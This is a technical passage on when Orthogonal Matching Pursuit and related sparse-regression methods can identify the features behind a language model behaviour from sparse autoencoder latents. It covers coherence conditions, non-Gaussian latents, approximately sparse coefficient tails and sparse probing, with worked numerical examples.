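The correlation of x3 with Y is 0.99, while x1 and x2 each have a correlation of 0.71. OMP therefore picks x3 first, and a larger sample only makes this more certain.

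OMP's next step depends on the noise in Y. Suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 and use the threshold for 16,384 features, which is 6.2. After OMP has picked x3, the residual has a correlation of only 0.037 with x1 and with x2. With fewer than about 28,000 inputs, OMP usually stops there and returns {x3}, which contains neither influential feature. With many more inputs, it adds both and returns {x1, x2, x3}, but no number of inputs makes it return {x1, x2}.

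The Lasso has the same weakness, since Wainwright uses the same two conditions for it that Joseph uses for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. The L1 penalty is smaller for one coefficient of 1.4 on x3 than for two coefficients of 1. In a preprint of the same work, *Variable Selection in High Dimensions with Random Designs and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2011), Joseph notes that earlier research found a similar condition necessary for worst-case recovery with either method.

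Checking the condition only on the set that OMP returned would not reveal the problem, because the sum for x1 relative to {x3} is 0.7, which satisfies the condition. The condition has to hold for the true set, which nobody knows in advance.

### General and specific latents

Sparse autoencoders can produce this pattern through feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes splitting as a case where a broad unit in a small SAE is approximately the union of several nearly disjoint, more specific units in a larger one. Suppose a pool combines latents from both SAEs, and the broad latent fires on commas and full stops while two specific latents fire on one mark each. If both marks are rare and equally common, the broad latent after scaling is about 0.7 times the comma latent plus 0.7 times the full-stop latent. A behaviour that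 responds to both marks then reproduces the example above. With r equally common specific latents, the irrepresentable sum is √r, so the problem gets worse as the splitting gets finer.

In that case OMP's answer, "punctuation", may even be the better description. The broad latent and the specific latents predict almost equally well, and only intervening on the model could show which it uses.

If the pool comes from a single SAE, the broad latent may not exist. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks with no general punctuation latent, although the general concept may be what matters for behaviour. The pool then contains nothing that closely resembles the specific latents, but a behaviour that depends on one concept depends on several columns. This raises k, which increases the required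 sample size and lowers the coherence limit.

Absorption has a similar effect. A general latent stops firing on cases that a specific latent covers. In the example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), one latent represents India and another represents Asia except India. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model with two features, where the second occurs only with the first. At full absorption, the general latent does not fire when the second feature is present, and the specific latent provides the whole reconstruction. A regression must therefore add the two latents to recover the general concept. A general concept that has lost twenty special cases in this way takes 21 columns to represent.

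Without absorption, a general latent and its specific versions are strongly correlated. If two latents are on-off and rare, and the specific one fires only when the general one does, their correlation is about the square root of the fraction of the general latent's firings in which the specific one also fires. A specific latent that fires in a quarter of those cases has a correlation of about 0.5 with the general one. For the correlation to stay below 0.05, it would have to fire in fewer than one in 400.

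### Measured correlations

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) measures how much latents overlap in SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO. It compares each latent with its siblings, which share its parent in a hierarchy of concepts. About 1,700 latents on CLIP and 700 on DINO have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling, meaning that the inputs on which both latents fire make up more than half of the inputs on which either fires. When two rare latents overlap this much, the correlation between their firings is at least about 0.67, more than ten times the limit of 0.05. Most latents in these SAEs are quite distinct, but the coherence condition depends on the most correlated pair in the pool.

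*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) uses the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables. Latents with similar decoder directions have higher phi coefficients than randomly paired latents, and the difference is larger at layer 12 than at layer 0. High correlations are therefore concentrated among latents with similar decoder directions, so a small random sample of pairs is likely to miss the most correlated ones.

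Correlations between latents also depend on how a researcher builds the table. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for latents that occur in the same document, even if they fire at different tokens, and finds strongly associated pairs in samples of 5,000 to 10,000 documents. Nourbakhsh and colleagues built their table from maxima over a span, so latents that share a topic can correlate there too without ever firing on the same token.

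OMP can still succeed when correlations exceed 0.05, because the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every pair of features has the same positive correlation c, the irrepresentable sum is kc / (1 + (k − 1)c), which is below 1 for every c below 1. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, it is 0.91. In the first worked example, the noisy copy has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 and an irrepresentable sum of 0.9, and OMP selected the right features.

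The required sample is much larger: about 34 million inputs under Corollary 5 for a common correlation of 0.5. The general latent with four equally common, mutually exclusive special cases has a sum of 2, so no sample size is enough when those four special cases are the influential features.

### How far latents are from Gaussian

Joseph's Theorems 1 and 4 do not cover SAE latents, which are correlated and non-Gaussian. Theorem 1 does not allow the correlation, and Theorem 4 requires Gaussian columns.

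A latent is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest. *ContextBench* (2025), which selects latents from Gemma Scope, calls a latent low-density if it is active on fewer than 0.1 per cent of tokens and high-density if it is active on more than 0.5 per cent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense only if it is active more than 10 per cent of the time. Frequencies also vary widely within an SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that in the median SAE the ten most frequent latents, out of thousands, supply 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input.

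Scaling a rare latent to mean 0 and variance 1 makes its values extreme when it fires. An on-off latent that is active on 0.1 per cent of rows then takes the value 31.6 when it fires. Its kurtosis, the average fourth power after scaling, is about 1,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Taking the maximum over each prompt reduces both figures. If firings are independent across tokens, the same latent is active on about 5 per cent of 50-token prompts, so its scaled value is 4.4 and its kurtosis is 18. Variation in the size of the activation when the latent fires would raise both kurtosis figures.

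This affects the error probability. If a latent fires on only one row in the sample, its OMP statistic is roughly that row's residual divided by the typical residual size. OMP will therefore select the latent if that residual is more than 6.2 times the typical size. Residuals this large are likely, because an influential latent that OMP has not yet selected leaves a few very large ones. The researcher can avoid the most obvious errors by dropping latents that fire on only a few rows, but the guarantee then covers only the latents that remain.

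Regressing a wrong column on the influential features splits it into a part they predict and a remainder uncorrelated with them. The proof also uses the Gaussian assumption to conclude that this remainder is independent of the influential features, which doesn't follow for latents. For example, if a latent fires only when two influential latents fire together, its remainder still depends on their product. If the behaviour contains an interaction between those two latents, ε depends on the same product. OMP can then select the third latent however many inputs there are, even if the irrepresentable condition holds.

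Synthetic data can show how OMP behaves when the data aren't Gaussian. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features whose base firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4. It arranges 10,880 of these features in trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does, and correlates firings across the whole set. The benchmark is designed to test SAEs, but one could also define a behaviour on ten of the known features and count how often OMP finds them. This would give an error rate for that synthetic distribution but wouldn't prove anything about a real model's latents.

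### Checking pairs of features

A researcher can test the coherence limit, unlike most of the other assumptions. One matrix product gives the sample correlations of all 134 million pairs in a pool of 16,384 features. The pool of 425,984 latents across 26 layers has 91 billion pairs, which is still manageable in blocks.

Sampling error is the harder part. At the 39,400 inputs that Corollary 5 requires for independent features, the largest sample correlation that arises by chance is about 0.031, which is too close to the limit of 0.05 for a useful test. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 388,000 inputs, ten times as many as the regression requires. The model's behaviour doesn't have to be measured on these inputs, but they must come from the same distribution as the regression's inputs, because correlations on web text, for example, are a poor guide to correlations on multiple-choice questions.

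Rare latents need even more data. Suppose all 16,384 latents fire independently on one row in 10,000, a rate Zhang and Wang use to illustrate how a uniform sample can miss a latent altogether. In 388,000 rows, each latent fires about 39 times. Around 1,000 pairs will fire together twice by chance, giving each of those pairs a sample correlation of about 0.05. A wider SAE makes this worse if it keeps the same number of latents active per example. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents on each example, produces at most Nk positive activations on N examples. With 50 active latents and a width of 16,384, the average latent fires on at most 0.3 per cent of examples.

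Showing that the coherence condition fails is much easier than showing that it holds. A single pair of latents with a correlation of 0.7 proves that it fails, and a few thousand rows can reveal such a pair if both latents fire often enough.

A less strict test uses the same correlations. It adds up each feature's k largest absolute correlations with other features and takes the largest total in the pool, M_k. If M_{k−1} + M_k is below 1, the irrepresentable condition holds with ω = M_k / (1 − M_{k−1}). A pool can pass this test even if two features have a correlation just under 0.5, provided that both are nearly uncorrelated with everything else. It still fails if it contains a general latent and a specific one that accounts for a quarter of the general latent's firings.

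### Checking every subset

Testing the eigenvalue and irrepresentable conditions directly would require checking every set of k features, and there are 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten. The eigenvalue condition is closely related to the restricted isometry property, which requires the table's isometry constant δ_k to be at most some δ below 1. This means that the eigenvalues for every set of k columns must lie between the bounds s_min = 1 − δ and s_max = 1 + δ.

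Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2012), prove that testing this property is NP-hard, because an efficient test would also solve the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Tillmann and Pfetsch, in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012), prove that both computing the isometry constant and certifying the property for a given constant between 0 and 1 are NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do either for every table. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the hardness result to approximate certification.

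These are worst-case results, so a particular table may be easy to certify. If its coherence is small enough, the pairwise test certifies it at once. The 2017 paper calls the difficulty of certifying tables drawn from a natural distribution the most important open question in the area. The proofs also concern restricted isometry, so they don't settle how hard it is to check the irrepresentable condition.

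A researcher can still search for violations by treating each latent in turn as the behaviour, running OMP on the other latents for k steps, and adding up the absolute coefficients. If the sum is clearly above 1, the selected features break the condition. In the three-variable example, running OMP on x3 selects x1 and x2 and gives a sum of 1.4. The search takes 16,384 regressions, which is feasible. If it finds no violations, the condition may still fail for a set it did not check.

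### Guarantees on prediction

Some results allow strongly correlated features but give weaker guarantees. In *Submodular meets Spectral*, Das and Kempe (2011) compare the variance in Y that OMP explains after k steps with the variance explained by the best possible set of k features, without assuming that the behaviour is sparse.

Their main quantity is the submodularity ratio. Let R²(L) be the share of the variance of Y that a set L explains. For a set U, the ratio γ_{U,k} is the smallest value of

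Σ_{x∈A} [R²(L ∪ {x}) − R²(L)] / [R²(L ∪ A) − R²(L)]

over all L inside U and all sets A of at most k features outside L. The numerator adds up what the features in A contribute one at a time, and the denominator is what they contribute together. A small ratio means that some features are useful only in combination, which a greedy algorithm cannot see. Das and Kempe prove that

R²(Ŝ) ≥ (1 − exp(−γ_{Ŝ,k} · λ_min(2k))) · OPT

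where OPT is the best R² that any k features achieve, and λ_min(2k) is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any 2k features. For uncorrelated features the bound is 63 per cent of the optimum.

In the three-variable example without noise, OMP with k = 2 selects x3 and then one of the other two. This pair explains 98 per cent of the variance, while {x1, x2} explains all of it, so OMP predicts almost perfectly with the wrong pair. The theorem guarantees only 0.04 per cent of the optimum here, because the ratio is 0.04 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01. The ratio is low because, once x3 is selected, x1 and x2 each add 0.04 per cent of the variance but together add 2 per cent.

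On the data sets that Das and Kempe tested, the submodularity ratio was much larger than the smallest eigenvalues, which helps explain why greedy selection often works on nearly singular data. Both quantities are hard to compute for a large pool of features because each involves a minimum over subsets, and Das and Kempe note that finding the smallest sparse eigenvalue is NP-hard. A researcher who only wants to know how well the selected features predict can measure R² on held-out inputs instead. The theorem adds a comparison with the best set of the same size.

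*Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) studies features that correlate because they share a few hidden causes. For SAE latents, these could be the language or topic of a prompt. The features' covariance matrix is Σ = L + D, where L has rank h, the number of hidden causes, and D is diagonal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a matrix of the same form, in which L has rank 25, to correlate the firings in their synthetic data.

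The ordinary Lasso can do badly in this setting. When hidden causes account for most of a column's variance, the part specific to that column is small, and using it requires a large coefficient, which the L1 penalty discourages. Kelner and colleagues rescale the columns, which corrects for this without knowing the hidden causes. They bound the method's prediction error on fresh inputs, given a sample of order (k² + h) log p. For k = 10 and h = 25, the factor multiplying log p is 125, compared with 10 for independent features. They also show, assuming a conjecture about the power of low-degree polynomials, that no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed on all problems of this kind with substantially fewer than k² log p samples. The error bound applies to the rescaled Lasso, not to OMP, and it does not establish which features the method selects.

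### Identifying features by least squares

In the three-variable example, the data contain enough information to identify x1 and x2. An ordinary least-squares regression on all three features gives coefficients close to 1, 1 and 0. OMP fails because it never removes the first feature it selects.

This matters because the sample sizes in Corollary 5 are larger than the pool. With 39,400 inputs and 16,384 features, a researcher can fit all the coefficients at once and test each against zero, correcting for the number of tests. If the features are independent and the noise is Gaussian and independent of them, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.0066σ. The tests then recover the influential set when every non-zero coefficient exceeds about 0.07σ, compared with 0.158σ for Corollary 5 at the same error probability of 0.0003.

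Least squares also needs no irrepresentable condition. Correlation increases the standard error of feature j's coefficient by a factor of 1/√(1 − R_j²), where R_j² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. For x1 in the example, this factor is about 5. The researcher can compute it for every feature from the table, and so can measure how much precision is lost to correlation instead of making an assumption about 4 × 10³⁵ subsets. The tests are also valid for the specific table being analysed and don't require Gaussian features.

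The method requires more inputs than features, so it can't be used with 4,000 prompts, or with a pool of 425,984 latents and a sample of ordinary size. *No penalty no tears* (Wang, Dunson and Leng, 2016) gives a method for smaller samples. It starts from the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly, keeps the largest entries, refits those by least squares and thresholds again. The paper proves that this finds the right features with probability tending to 1 if there is a bound on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. But the bound on the failure probability grows like κ⁴, and κ is about 200 in the three-variable example. That bound also contains unspecified constants, so it can't be used to calculate an error probability for a particular n and p.

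In one of their simulations, with 200 rows and 1,000 columns, the 15 influential variables formed three groups of near-copies. A ridge version of their method and the elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a squared one, did best, and the other methods, including the Lasso, failed. Every copy was influential, so the task was to keep whole groups. A pool of duplicated or split latents would require separating an influential feature from an irrelevant copy, which the simulation did not test.

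## When the influential set is only approximately sparse

A behaviour of a language model may depend slightly on thousands of latents. Exact sparsity doesn't allow for such a behaviour, because it counts every latent with a non-zero coefficient as a true feature, however small its effect. Joseph's Theorem 4 covers this case for Gaussian features. It requires OMP to find only the large coefficients, and it allows small non-zero ones if the sum of their absolute values is small enough.

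### Large coefficients and the tail

The theorem measures coefficients against the noise level σμₙ, where

μₙ = √(2 log p / n)

If the features are uncorrelated, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of about σ/√n, and the largest of the p estimation errors is about σμₙ. A coefficient below this level is hard to tell from chance. With 16,384 features and 39,400 inputs, this level is 0.022σ.

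Joseph defines the influential set relative to this level:

S = { j : |β_j| > νσμₙ }

The constant ν is often 1. The coefficients outside S form the tail, which must satisfy

Σ_{j∉S} |β_j| ≤ ησμₙ

where η may grow at most in proportion to k. Let η̄ = η/k̄ be the allowance per influential feature. With ten influential features, η̄ = 1 and 377,000 inputs, the tail may add up to 0.072σ. That is enough for ten coefficients just below the noise level, or for 1,000 coefficients a hundredth of that size.

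OMP needs a higher threshold than in the exactly sparse case, because features in the tail have real correlations with the behaviour and must still stay out of the selected set. The threshold becomes τ₁ = ρτ, where

ρ = [1 + ν₁(1 + 1/√k̄)] / (1 − ω)

ν₁ = ν + ωη̄

and ω comes from the coherence limit. For ten independent features and ν = 1, ρ is 2.3, which raises the threshold from 6.2 to 14.4. If the coherence is 0.025 and η̄ = 1, ρ is 5.9.

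The user therefore needs an upper bound on η̄ to run the algorithm as the theorem prescribes, but one is hard to get from the data. Suppose the user fits all 16,384 coefficients by least squares on 377,000 inputs and adds up their absolute values. Even if the whole tail is zero, estimation error contributes about 22σ to the sum, roughly 300 times the limit of 0.072σ.

### What OMP finds and what it may miss

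With the raised threshold and a large enough sample, OMP selects only features in S, and the squared coefficients of those it misses average at most α. Corollary 5 turns this into two limits. Let

r = 2r₂ρ√(1 + a)

If every coefficient in S exceeds rσμₙ in absolute value, OMP returns exactly S. Otherwise it still finds every feature whose coefficient exceeds r√k·σμₙ.

The second limit contains √k because the theorem bounds only the average. If OMP misses k features, one of them could account for nearly all of the sum of squares, so its coefficient could be √k times the typical size.

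For ten independent features with ν = 1, η̄ = 1 and a = 1, the corollary requires 377,000 inputs, compared with 39,400 for exact sparsity. With 377,000 inputs, r is 22, so exact recovery is guaranteed only if no coefficient lies between 1 and 22 times the noise level. OMP may miss a single coefficient as large as 70 times the noise level, or 0.5σ. A behaviour whose coefficients shrink gradually has no such gap, so the theorem guarantees recovery of only part of its influential set.

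Joseph also bounds the total error in the coefficients. For ν = 1,

‖β̂ − β‖² ≤ C Σ_j min(β_j², σ²μₙ²), with C = (4/9)r²

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares OMP with an imaginary statistician who knows which coefficients are worth estimating. For each coefficient, the oracle either estimates it, which adds about σ²/n to the squared error, or sets it to zero, which adds β_j². Joseph's bound replaces σ²/n with σ²μₙ², which is larger by a factor of 2 log p, and multiplies the total by C, which is about 216 in the example. The bound doesn't require OMP to find every feature in S. Similar inequalities exist for the Lasso.

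### How the small coefficients enter the proof

The proof again uses a hypothetical run of OMP on the influential columns alone. Now the contributions of the tail join the noise in that run:

ε̃ = X_rest β_rest + ε

where X_rest holds the columns outside S. These columns help to produce ε̃, so the residuals of the hypothetical run now contain their effects.

Joseph deals with this by splitting each variable into parts. First,

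ε̃ = X_S g + √d·W

The vector g describes how far the influential features can imitate the tail, and it shifts their apparent coefficients. W is standard Gaussian noise independent of X_S, and d is the variance of what remains. Each wrong column then splits into three parts:

X_j = X_S a_j + b_j W + Z_j

The first and last parts play the same roles as in the earlier proof for correlated features. The middle part is the column's overlap with the new noise.

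Joseph shows that |b_j| is at most ν₁μₙ, so, except with small probability, the middle part adds at most ν₁τ(1 + 1/√k̄) to the column's statistic. The chance contribution of Z_j is at most τ, as before. Together they are at most (1 − ω)τ₁, so the earlier argument works with τ₁ as the threshold.

If the features are independent, b_j is β_j/√d. The extra term is then the column's own small effect, which grows like √n and would eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

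The argument allows noise to correlate with the columns only if the correlation comes from small linear effects of features in the pool. The original noise ε must still be independent of X.

### A power law

Suppose the sorted coefficients follow |β_j| = j^(−s), up to a constant factor. With ν = 1, the last influential coefficient is about equal to the noise level, so k^(−s) ≈ σμₙ. For s above 1, replacing the tail sum by an integral gives

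Σ_{j>k} j^(−s) ≈ k^(1−s)/(s − 1) = k·σμₙ/(s − 1)

so η̄ is about 1/(s − 1). The condition holds for every s above 1 but becomes more demanding as s approaches 1. At s = 1 the sum over a finite pool gives η̄ ≈ log(p/k), which grows without limit as p does. Below 1 it grows like a power of p.

The table gives the number of samples that Corollary 5 requires when ten of 16,384 coefficients exceed the noise level at that sample size. It uses the finite pool, so η̄ is 5.2 at s = 1.1 instead of 10.

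| s | η̄ | Inputs, independent features | Inputs, coherence 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 377,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 551,000 | 15 million |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 1.1 million | 188 million |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.5 million | 547 million |
| 0.5 | 79 | 14 million | 3 trillion |

With a pool of 425,984 latents, η̄ would stay at 1.0 for s = 2 but rise from 79 to 411 for s = 0.5.

Part of this growth comes from a simplification in the proof. Joseph bounds the variance the tail adds to the noise by ν₁η̄kμₙ²σ², then replaces kμₙ² with 1. At 377,000 inputs, kμₙ² is about 0.0005. If we keep the smaller value, the figure in every row for independent features falls to about 200,000 inputs, whatever the exponent.

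Correlated features still need more data as the tail gets heavier. With the same correction, a coherence of 0.025 requires 1.8 million inputs at s = 2 and 26 million at s = 1. A wrong column can pick up a little of every coefficient in the tail, and these contributions add up if they have the same sign. The limit on the sum of absolute values controls this total.

### The influential set changes with the sample

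More data lowers μₙ, so for fixed ν more coefficients exceed the noise level and S grows. Under the power law, k grows like n^(1/(2s)). If s = 2 and the largest coefficient is σ, the coefficients are σ, σ/4, σ/9 and so on. With these coefficients and independent features, Corollary 5 first applies at about 431,000 inputs.

| Inputs | Noise level | Features in S | Guaranteed to be found | Probably found | Coherence limit 1/(2k) |
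|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 431,000 | 0.0067σ | 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.042 |
| 4.3 million | 0.0021σ | 21 | 2 | 12 | 0.024 |
| 43 million | 0.0007σ | 38 | 3 | 22 | 0.013 |

The fifth column comes from a rough calculation. OMP stops when the largest remaining coefficient is about τ₁σ/√n, which is roughly three times the noise level here. It would therefore find about half of S, but the theorem guarantees far fewer features.

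The oracle inequality is more informative in this example. At 431,000 inputs, it limits the squared error of the coefficients to 0.15σ², while the squared coefficients add up to 1.08σ². But the first feature accounts for most of that total, so an estimate that got only the first coefficient right and set the others to zero would have a squared error of 0.08σ², which is within the bound.

The last column is a problem for real features, whose correlations don't shrink as the sample grows. With few inputs the sample is too small for the corollary, and with many inputs S contains so many features that the coherence limit drops below the actual correlations. In this example, with ν = 1 and a = 1, no sample size satisfies the corollary once two features have a correlation above about 0.01.

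If a researcher raises ν in proportion to √n to keep S fixed, the tail's sum stays the same while σμₙ shrinks, so η̄ also grows like √n. The sample size that Corollary 5 requires then grows like n², and the guarantee eventually stops applying.

The certificate therefore has to state n and ν. Two researchers who study the same behaviour with different sample sizes can get different lists that are both correct. A feature's absence from S means only that its coefficient was below the noise level of that sample.

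### Other ways to allow small coefficients

Joseph compares the result with Cun-Hui Zhang and Jian Huang's 2008 work on the Lasso. Both results assume that all but k coefficients have a small absolute sum, but Zhang and Huang put no separate limit on individual coefficients in this tail. A tail coefficient can then be as large as order kσμₙ, which may exceed some of the k coefficients outside the tail, so finding those k features exactly is no longer a sensible goal. Zhang and Huang instead require the selected set to have size of order k and a least-squares fit on it to come close to Xβ. For interpretability, this would certify a short list of features that predicts well, but individual features on the list might have no effect.

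Ching-Kang Ing and Tze Leung Lai (2011) study OMP under the assumption that the absolute values of all the coefficients have a bounded sum. After m steps, the prediction error is of order

1/m + m log p / n

The first term is what the selected features still leave out, and the second is the cost of estimating more coefficients. The total is smallest when m is of order √(n / log p), which is 64 for 39,400 inputs and 16,384 features, ignoring constants. Their stopping rule runs OMP for about that many steps and then goes back to the step that minimises

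n log σ̂²_m + m·wₙ log p

where σ̂²_m is the mean squared residual after m steps and wₙ sets the size of the penalty. The rule doesn't require the user to know k or η̄, but their results describe the limit of large n and give no error probability for a particular sample.

Other results bound OMP's approximation error instead of identifying features. Albert Cohen, Wolfgang Dahmen and Ronald DeVore (2017) show that, under a restricted isometry condition, OMP's error after a constant multiple of k steps is within a constant factor of the best error possible with k columns. They give a simpler proof of Zhang's worst-case theorem and extend it to targets that are not sparse. *Error estimates for orthogonal matching pursuit and random dictionaries* (2011) bounds the error using a stronger isometry property, which random dictionaries satisfy with overwhelming probability.

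A short list of features can predict a behaviour well even when the coefficients decay too slowly for the theorem to certify which features belong on it. For uncorrelated features, the variance left out by the best k features is the sum of the squared coefficients in the tail, and this sum converges whenever s is above 1/2. At s = 0.75, the best 100 features out of 16,384 explain about 93 per cent of the variance explained by the whole pool, but Joseph's tail condition fails at that exponent as p grows.

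### How concentrated feature effects are

Whether the tail condition is realistic depends on how quickly feature effects decay in real models. Recent studies mostly measure this decay using circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce a behaviour, and attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output.

Some behaviours need few components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked components by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 held-out pairs. To test a circuit, they set every component outside it to its average value and measured how much of the logit difference between the singular and plural verb survived. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's components to their averages and leaving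 the rest unchanged. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position.

Even k = 200 is large for Joseph's theorem. With a pool of that size, exact sparsity and independent features, Corollary 5 would require about 780,000 inputs, and the coherence limit would be 0.0025.

The same study shows that a behaviour can be sparse in one set of features and dense in another computed from the same MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). When Arora and colleagues used the block's outputs as features, the circuits were about 100 times larger than when they used the values inside the block, taken before its final matrix multiplication.

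Other measurements show a long tail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares pairs of inputs to Gemma 2 2B and scores the latents whose activation differs between the two. Between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example have a non-zero score, or 2.5 to 7.3 per cent of the pool. Exact sparsity with ten features describes these examples poorly, though most of the scores could be tiny.

We can estimate a decay rate from figures in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The paper ranks the features active on a prompt by the absolute size of their influence on the output, and keeps the smallest set that holds 95 per cent of the total. This typically cuts the number of features from between 600 and 5,000 to between 200 and 700. If 600 features reduce to 200 and 5,000 reduce to 700, a power law with s of about 1.3 fits both cases. Then η̄ is about 3 in a large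 pool, which is within the theorem's range but near the boundary.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found slower decay when they measured a model's whole output distribution. They treated each of ten language models (7 to 14 billion parameters) as a graph whose edges carry vectors between token positions and layers. For 5,000 short Wikipedia passages, they built subgraphs by adding the edges with the largest vectors first. About 0.1 per cent of the edges recovered the most likely next token, and 1 per cent recovered 40 to 60 per cent of the probability mass. Recovering more than 60 per cent took about ten times as many edges.

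After the first 10 per cent of the probability mass, the mass recovered grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of edges, m, so the m-th edge added an amount proportional to 1/m. This is a power law with s = 1, where the tail condition fails as p grows. The comparison is loose, because edges are not SAE latents and probability mass is not a sum of separate effects. Kervadec and colleagues also ordered the edges by the size of their vectors, and ordering them by measured effect might show faster decay.

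Influence can also be more concentrated in one part of a model than in another. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces influence separately through the parts of FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, that process the image and the text prompt. A few features account for much of the influence in the image part, while influence in the text part is spread more evenly.

Many published graphs leave out most of the tail. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the top nodes that together hold 80 per cent of the influence, and *DifFRACT* uses the same cut-off for each side of the model. This makes a graph easier to read, but readers can infer little from the number of nodes about how the remaining 20 per cent is distributed.

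### The share lost to reconstruction error

These counts can also hide what the features fail to capture. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each graph includes error nodes for the difference between the true output and the prediction, so that the graph reproduces the model exactly on the given input. Arora and colleagues likewise include an SAE's error term as a circuit node if its attribution is high enough. One such node can combine the effects of many unidentified features, so a small circuit is weaker evidence of sparsity when it contains error nodes.

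The amount lost depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents. The SAE preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance on a common measure that uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. The loss with the SAE in place matched that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

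Gao and colleagues also measured a kind of sparsity that is easily confused with the one Joseph's theorem requires. In GPT-2 small, they set one latent at a time to zero and recorded the change in every logit at that position and the next 15. They then computed (L1/L2)² for the vector of changes, the squared ratio of the sum of absolute values to the Euclidean length. This effective count equals m when m entries have the same size and the rest are zero. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10 to 14 per cent of the logits, while removing one coordinate of the activation affected 60 per cent.

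That result measures how many outputs one latent affects, but the theorem depends on how many latents affect one output. Even if each latent affected only a tenth of the logits, one logit could still depend on every latent. Applying the same formula to a behaviour's coefficients would be closer to what the theorem requires. For the power law with 16,384 features, the formula gives an effective number of features of 2.5 at s = 2 and 64 at s = 1.

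### From attributions to regression coefficients

An attribution score measures a latent's effect on one prompt, while β_j also depends on how often the latent fires. Suppose a latent adds one logit to the behaviour whenever it fires, and it fires on a fraction f of inputs. Scaling the latent's column to variance 1 makes its coefficient √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.5 logits if the latent fires on half of inputs and 0.032 if it fires on one in 1,000.

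The two latents have the same effect when they fire, but the rare one can easily fall into the tail. If σ is one logit and ten features are influential, the rare latent exceeds the noise level only above about 19,000 inputs. OMP with the raised threshold would need about 208,000 inputs to select it, and the latent would fire on only about 208 of them. A researcher who cares about a rare failure can include more prompts where it occurs. This raises f and the coefficient, but the certificate then applies to that mixture of prompts, not to ordinary use.

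## Sparse probing and other ways of choosing features from activations

Few interpretability researchers choose features with OMP. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the usual practice as ranking latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour, using correlations, differences between class means or a separate statistical test for each latent. Researchers also train sparse probes, which are classifiers or regressions that predict a label from a few features.

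Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared the main rules for choosing the features in a sparse probe in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They probed neurons in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 properties of text, such as its language or the tense of a verb. In their study Y is a label on the input, but the same rules also work when Y is a behaviour of the model, such as whether it answers correctly.

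### Scoring features one at a time

The simplest rule compares the average value of each feature on the two classes:

s_j = | (1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} X_ij − (1/|N|) Σ_{i∈N} X_ij |

where P is the set of inputs that have the property and N is the set of those that don't. The researcher keeps the k features with the highest scores and trains a logistic regression on them.

This ranking makes sense only if the features have similar scales. Suppose latent A averages 5 on P and 4 on N, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each class, while latent B equals 0.5 on every input in P and 0 on every input in N. B separates the classes perfectly, but A has the higher score, 1 against 0.5.

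Correlation removes the scale. If a share π of the inputs has the property, then

|r_j| = √(π(1 − π)) · s_j / sd_j

where sd_j is the feature's standard deviation over all inputs. With classes of equal size, A has a correlation of 0.32 with the label and B has a correlation of 1. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the F-statistic, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. For two classes it equals (n − 2)r²/(1 − r²), so it gives the same ranking as |r|. With standardised columns, the top feature in this ranking is also OMP's first pick, but later picks can differ.

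Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, not just a linear one. If f records whether a latent fires, its score is

I(f; y) = Σ p(f, y) log [ p(f, y) / (p(f) p(y)) ]

summed over the four combinations of f and y. For neurons, which take continuous values, Gurnee and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour estimate. The score can find a neuron that has the same average on both classes but varies far more on one of them. A linear probe cannot use such a neuron, however, so the rule can waste some of its k places.

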